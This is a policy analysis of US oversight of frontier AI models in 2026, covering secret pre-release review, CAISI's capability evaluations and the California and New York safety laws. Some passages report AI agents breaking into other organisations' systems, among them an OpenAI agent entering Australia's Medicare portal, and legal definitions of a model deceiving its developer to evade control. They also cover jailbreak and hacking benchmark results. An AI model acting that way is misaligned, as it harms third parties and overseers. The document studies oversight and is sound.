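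Commerce reversed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the government had assessed the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. He allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, stayed offline.

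A letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to the email company Paubox, Anthropic had by then built new classifiers, programs that screen users' prompts and the model's answers, and CAISI had stress-tested them. Lutnick wrote on X that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (post carried by GovCon Wire). He did not announce what score or level of resistance to jailbreaks had earned the approval, so another developer could not tell from this episode what its own model would need.

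### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 during the same two weeks. Two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science policy, asked the company to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

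OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 organisations (the figure is from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the restriction as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

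The two offices cited security concerns, but gave less public justification than in Anthropic's case. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got access. Officials approved customers case by case and did not publish their criteria. They did not name any test that GPT-5.6 had failed in June or any result that made it acceptable in July.

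### The unpublished framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so people outside the government had expected to read the framework. The official replied that the government did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

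The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies. Only participants would see the details. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework was still unpublished as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

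Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text and its legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act in August, and sued on 1 September. On 30 October, the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government withheld them despite a September agreement with the group.

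Even so, the government had to supply an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark about unclassified material. The government cited a draft executive order from 24 May as the legal basis, but withheld that order too.

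The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name trusted partners cleared to use a "covered model" before its release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Developers therefore appear to propose some of their customers as partners, and officials clear them. Officials were clearing partners weeks before the framework existed and continued after it. The messages do not establish that any of the models had crossed the NSA's threshold, because in June officials were already using "covered" for models under export controls.

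*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it restricts sharing them with foreign governments. The refusal of 30 October left both questions open.

### Is this a licensing system?

Critics call this de facto licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, Conner argues that the administration now determines what standard a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, with no explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but it did so two weeks after the Commerce Department forced a competitor's models offline.

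Kessler's testimony supports this reading. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler, who heads the export control agency BIS, replied that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal", with which BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose maker bypassed the order's process. That gives developers good reason to treat the process as compulsory.

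Defenders of the order can point to section 3(c) and to the developers' reactions. Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Conner thinks the export controls starkly contradict section 3(c), but legally they probably did not, because the clause only prevents section 3 itself from being read as authorising licensing. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing powers intact, and Commerce relied on export law. The disclaimer therefore gives developers less protection than it seems to, because the government can still try to block a release under another law, though not under this order.

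Anthropic was literally subject to a licence requirement for 18 days in June. OpenAI faced a request with an obvious implied threat. Whether the process since August counts as licensing depends partly on seven pages that the critics cannot read. Ordinary licensing would be easier on developers in one respect, because applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal.

Tillipman's main concern is that government purchasing could also make the NSA process compulsory in practice, without a licensing rule. An agency could give a bidder extra points for having taken its model through the process, and later make this a condition of the contract. The large contractors would then demand the same of the companies whose models they build on. FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security, followed a similar path. It began as guidance for agencies and became a practical requirement for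 selling them cloud services.

The discretion also leaves room for favouritism. Conner imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the June letter was part of that fight. There is no public proof of this, but because the criteria were secret, the government could not easily answer the suspicion by showing that it had applied the same test to other developers.

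### Secret tests and outside assessors

The best reason for secrecy is that a published test stops working, because developers who knew the prompts, attack methods and scoring could train a model to do well or badly on those tasks. Tillipman, otherwise a critic, accepts this argument and defends confidential testing. She objects to keeping the standard and the designation secret as well, and to leaving no real way to challenge them.

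The NSA could publish its threshold without revealing its test networks. It could announce, for example, that a model is covered once it can break into a certain kind of defended network without human help. A developer could then aim for just below the threshold. But a developer in the voluntary process might learn roughly where the threshold is anyway, because the order lets officials share assessments "as appropriate".

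Early access has a separate justification: a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so defenders benefit from getting it first. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reported flaws and distribute patches. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the May draft, thought early access was worth the delay to developers. They admitted that a secret benchmark and a hand-picked list of partners would let officials favor some companies over others. But they worried more that, without a settled process, the government would get access through unofficial channels on terms that changed from case to case. The June letters and requests came close to this, even though Trump had already signed the order.

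The patching argument also counts against what Commerce did on 12 June. Commerce made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 from everyone at once, including defenders, and American operators of critical infrastructure began to regain access only two weeks later.

A second complaint is that the same agency writes the standard and applies it. If the NSA builds a poor test or misreads a result, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. They take no money from AI developers, so they gain nothing from a particular verdict. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish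 criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

An extra assessor would use up some of the 30 days. A bigger weakness is that many of these centres depend on funding from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, so they seem better able to catch technical mistakes than to resist political pressure.

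Tillipman's version would move more power away from the NSA. CAISI would publish a common method, accredited outside assessors would run the tests, and the NSA would contribute a confidential annex with what it knows about threats. She concedes that CAISI lacks the money and legal backing for this, which only Congress can supply.

Mayer Brown says Commerce could make a narrower change under its existing rules. It could list models with specified technical characteristics under 0Y521, a temporary category of the export control list. Every developer could then see in advance which models the government considers too dangerous to export freely.

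## What does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test, and with what authority?

CAISI runs the US government's unclassified tests of frontier models, mainly for their ability to hack and to help with biological and chemical weapons. Developers submit their models voluntarily, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. It has no power to demand a model or delay a release. Its main published reports compare models with one another, not with a stated level of danger.

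### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute and its British counterpart tested two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release and published reports on them in late 2024.

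Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as CIO Dive quoted him. The institute's standards had always been voluntary. A week earlier, Lutnick had described a place where people could ask whether a model was safe, and added "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

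Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed the view that the core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The testing agreements support the first view, because they continued after the change and more developers have since signed. The publications support the second, because the 2024 reports were about American models, while CAISI's main evaluations since the renaming have been about Chinese models, with American ones used for comparison.

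That shift follows the AI Action Plan, which President Trump issued in July 2025. The plan directed CAISI to work with developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks, and to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists further tasks: assessing American and adversary capabilities, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and security holes or foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

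By late October 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. All the evaluations described below carry the older name, CAISI.

### Which agency tests for which danger

In October 2024, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum that divided the testing of frontier models by type of risk and level of secrecy. The right-hand column shows what is left of that division.

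| Risk | October 2024 memorandum | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI Safety Institute for unclassified tests, NSA for classified ones | CAISI for unclassified tests; the NSA also sets the classified threshold |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute for unclassified tests; Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan classified ones | CAISI for unclassified tests |
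| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Absent from CAISI's list of risks; Energy is a partner agency |
| Models acting autonomously | AI Safety Institute | Absent from CAISI's list of risks |

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI currently leads unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The division of work between CAISI and the NSA therefore remains, and Executive Order 14409 strengthened the NSA's role.

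The last row matters most for loss of control. The memorandum had asked the institute to test whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. CAISI can still test for this because of the words "such as", but it is no longer explicitly assigned to, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

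The agencies meet in a taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The institute set it up in November 2024, although *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents it as new in May 2026. Its members come from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI convenes the group, and experts from the member agencies may join its evaluations and comment on them. This helps because CAISI is small and short of specialists such as virologists and weapons designers. TRAINS has not disclosed which benchmarks it uses.

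### What developers give and what they get back

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government evaluators get access to models before public release and can continue testing afterward. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. CAISI's more than 40 evaluations include some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased in May.

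In return, developers get the findings and a single point of contact in the government. OpenAI said its work with NIST produced insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. The flaws were in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives a more general reason for taking part: the government has national security knowledge that the company lacks.

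The government has not published the terms of the agreements. NIST's announcement mentions no duty to submit every model, no deadline and no penalty for leaving. A developer can also refuse to sign. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the testing would be done in classified environments, but NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing.

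### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months behind

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The cyber benchmark has 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems, in which a model must break into a practice system to find hidden text. CAISI estimated from a subset of the problems that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

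To combine the benchmarks into one score, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

chance that the model solves the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI assumes that a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance.

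CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. The model had matched American models that were only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included non-public tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. An outside tester can add these checks even without legal powers.

The combined score is a poor measure of danger. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, so hacking counts for a fifth of the total, as much as competition mathematics. None of the nine benchmarks measured help with weapons.

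### GLM-5.2 and the choice of benchmark

CAISI examined two of the named dangers in more depth when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results on two cyber benchmarks, the capture-the-flag set and ExploitBench. In ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible attack milestones that the model reaches across 41 such flaws. The table includes Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability.

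| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (US) | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 (US) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

These figures show that which models exceed a threshold would depend heavily on the test. Only Mythos Preview would exceed a limit of 50% on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 would also exceed that limit on the capture-the-flag problems, while Opus 4.8's score is too close to 50% to be sure, given its standard error of three percentage points.

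CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. It left in place the refusals that developers train into the models, so the scores may understate what an attacker with the model weights could do.

In separate tests, CAISI measured GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of attack without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

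The biological test did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently described a useless laboratory procedure would score as badly as one that described a working procedure. The result is evidence of GLM-5.2's willingness to answer, but a regulator could not use it alone to judge how much the model helps someone make a weapon.

### Kimi K3 and a simulated company network

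CAISI ran the test closest to a real attack jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

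Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The testers still concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it access and tells it to. They cautioned that the practice network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker to follow.

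The Kimi assessment also reports a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report a few weeks earlier gave 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The set-up may have differed. A gap this size is harmless when comparing models, but if the legal limit were 23%, it could determine whether a model can be released.

CAISI did not compare any of these results with a stated threshold for danger. It described GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026. Officials can use that comparison to judge how far China is behind, but to learn whether GLM-5.2 is dangerous, they would first need to know whether Opus 4.6 was. A stable lag can even be falsely reassuring, because if the best American models pass a dangerous level in April, a country eight months behind still reaches it in December.

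### The June instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about the reported pause on 26 June.

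CAISI nevertheless published two more evaluations. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It published its Kimi K3 results on 23 July. Both reports are about Chinese models, so officials may have meant the pause mainly for reports on American models, or they may have made exceptions.

In August, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) criticised CAISI for refusing to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI, and cited reports that it had removed documentation about its agreements with developers. In September 2025, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on political content.

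CAISI continues to publish on methods, but NIST's news list up to early December shows no evaluations of particular models after Kimi K3. A November Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), states that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which is right only about those evaluations. CAISI has issued practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, and on 24 November it released a draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February 2027. An agreed way to measure uplift would help regulators who now have only the phrase "meaningful uplift". An earlier CAISI draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, offered its practices for voluntary adoption.

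Scale AI, a company partner of CAISI, has also published a test that the two built together. The benchmark, released in October, has 600 chemistry questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. The government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and that the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. This benchmark also sets no score at which a model counts as dangerous. It measures how much chemistry a model knows. To find out how much a model helps a novice, testers would have to compare novices who use it with novices who do not.

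### Budget, staff and legal basis

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year with overheads, for example, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. NIST gives no headcount on its page about CAISI, but the Associated Press calls the office "tiny" and notes that staff have left.

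The center has also lacked steady leadership. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director in April 2026 because of his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. The Associated Press reports that Fall resigned, while Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted him. NIST's head is now also the center's acting director.

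Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others expect the closer connection to give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Few evaluations are now public, so outsiders would have trouble noticing altered findings.

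CAISI's legal basis is weak. NIST's description of CAISI's tasks cites no statute, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the 2025 reform in a press statement. A later secretary could presumably reverse it as easily. CAISI's work with Scale rests on a cooperative research and development agreement, an ordinary contract under which a federal laboratory and a company share research. It binds only companies that sign it. Bills in Congress would give the Commerce Department stronger powers over frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

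### Is a voluntary tester enough?

The case for the present arrangement is that it already gives evaluators access to the leading American companies' models. Five companies have signed, and they hand over models without safeguards, which they might resist doing if the results could be used to punish them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that compulsory tests before release would slow American developers and might let large companies shape the rules to shut out open-source competitors.

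However, the developers' cooperation does not prove that compulsion is unnecessary. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May that they recognised a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". If that is their reason, the voluntary system depends on a credible threat of a compulsory one, and could weaken when the threat fades. The system also has gaps, since Meta was not among the five companies and nothing in NIST's announcement stops a signatory from withholding a model it is worried about.

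CAISI's findings can have consequences when another agency uses them, as BIS apparently did for the June controls on Anthropic's models. This gives developers a reason for caution, because tests of a model they submit voluntarily could produce the evidence for a licence requirement. None of the five developers has publicly withdrawn.

CAISI has carried out 40 evaluations, but the public has seen only a few of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they choose. That is too strong overall, but closer to the truth for the tests the public has seen. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes the cars, publishes the results and sets national standards.

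A voluntary tester seems adequate for informing the government as long as the main developers keep taking part, but it cannot enforce a limit. No developer needs CAISI's approval, and CAISI cannot order a halt in training. Its position is weakest with foreign open-weight models. It published the Kimi K3 results four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. If the tests had found something far worse, CAISI could have warned American companies to patch their systems, but it had no legal means of stopping the release.

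## What do American state laws and federal bills require developers to test?

CAISI cannot compel developers to do anything, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already binds the largest ones, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do so from 1 January 2027. Neither law specifies which tests to run or what score would make a model too dangerous to release. Each developer chooses and publishes its own capability thresholds and tests, and the state can fine it for ignoring them. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a model.

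### Whom the state laws cover

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment found that state bills after the fight over SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

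| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (final version) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as California |
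| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Older summaries of New York's law give figures that an amendment has since replaced. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, for example, lists 100 deaths and $100 million in spending on computing. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

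The compute threshold is the same as in Biden's order, but SB 53 closes a gap left by BIS by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Neither state copied Biden's lower threshold for biological models, so a specialised biological model can fall outside both laws however dangerous it is.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act identified large developers by their spending, but the final version uses revenue. A start-up that spent $1 billion of its investors' money on training before selling anything would have counted as a large developer under the first version. Under the final version, it only has to publish a basic report on each new model and does not have to publish thresholds, even if its model is as capable as Google's.

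The definition of catastrophic risk covers all three of the dangers that this comparison began with. Under SB 53, the deaths or damage must come from a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

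The second item covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own, but apparently not one that coaches a human hacker through the same attack. The definition is also limited to a single incident, so if a model helped with two separate attacks that each killed 30 people, neither would pass the 50-person threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft from June 2026 left out the words "single incident". That draft could have counted the two attacks together.

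### Who chooses the thresholds and tests

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, in the words of the bill digest on CalMatters. The framework explains how the company handles catastrophic risk. It must describe, among other things, the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose such a risk, how the company assesses models against them, and how it reduces the risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this part of the law as requiring more transparency about thresholds.

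SB 53 determines which companies must have thresholds but lets those companies choose them. One developer could promise to run a month-long laboratory trial with novices, while another could promise to give the model 200 multiple-choice questions and treat any score under 90% as safe. California has no obvious way under SB 53 to reject the second framework for being weak, as long as the company describes it honestly and follows it.

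Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it may report that none did. It must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which is useful because a company may use a model for months before releasing it. New York's final law imposes similar duties on frameworks and reports. Its drafters removed a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

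New York's new office can make rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This power might let the office demand more detail from developers later.

Under SB 53, a large developer in California breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and the law gives the state no power to stop a release. A developer that skipped its own biological tests could pay the fine and keep selling the model, although the embarrassment might hurt it more than the fine.

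### One company's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document older than either state law, sets such thresholds. In the version that applied in May 2025, one was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and then use them. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic promised to strengthen its protection of the model's weights and its safeguards against misuse.

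To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had a version of the model without its safeguards. Graders gave the internet-only group an average score of 25% and the group with the model 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the stronger protections, including classifiers that block dangerous answers about biology.

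This was a cautious decision, and the trial came closer to measuring real help than a chemistry quiz does. But writing a plan is much easier than growing a pathogen, and the word "significantly" left Anthropic to decide whether the gap between 25% and 63% was acceptable. Another company could get the same scores in the same trial and conclude that its model was below the threshold. An official enforcing SB 53 would have no state-set number to challenge that conclusion with.

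Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework in this way, but requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

There seems to be good reason to let developers choose their tests rather than write particular ones into a statute. Developers know their models best, tests become outdated within months, and a benchmark written into law today would soon be too easy. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies and press the weaker ones to improve. These reasons give less support to letting the company that wants to release a model also decide what counts as a pass, since an agency could set that level and revise it every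 year.

### Which incidents developers must report

Both state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" after they happen. In California, these include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

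Many of the break-ins of 2026 may fall outside that list. In June, an OpenAI agent entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of it in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). California's reporting deadline would not apply to this incident if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June federal draft would not have required actual harm, but it also left out deception of the developer.

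### Attempts to override the state laws

Since 2025, Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee tied a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules to federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium the next month. President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and broadband funding cuts, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both statutes stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

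The next attempt to override state laws, a draft called the Great American AI Act, included a concession to the states' supporters. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the override could have reached state laws on frontier developers, while another part of the draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

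Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that it would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Congress did not act on it quickly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

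### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

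| Part of a usable rule | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and threshold | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing decision on each advanced model | Safety standards that the government would set |
| Duty to test | Federal evaluation regime | Evaluation regime tied to approval | Tests before internal or external use |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
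| Consequence | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release; developers are liable for unintended actions against others |

All three bills are much stronger than the state laws on the last two parts, because someone other than the developer would test the model and the government could stop it. They are weaker on the first part, because their summaries contain no figure comparable to the invented 46% success rate for cyberattacks. Under SAFE, officials would write the standards after the bill passed. This order is sensible, since Congress is badly placed to choose a hacking benchmark, but it means nobody can yet tell which current models would fail.

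Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would turn something like the administration's current practice into law. FRONTIER's approach is looser. Without binding standards, the government could find it hard to use the bill's power to block models, because a blocked company would ask which rule it had broken.

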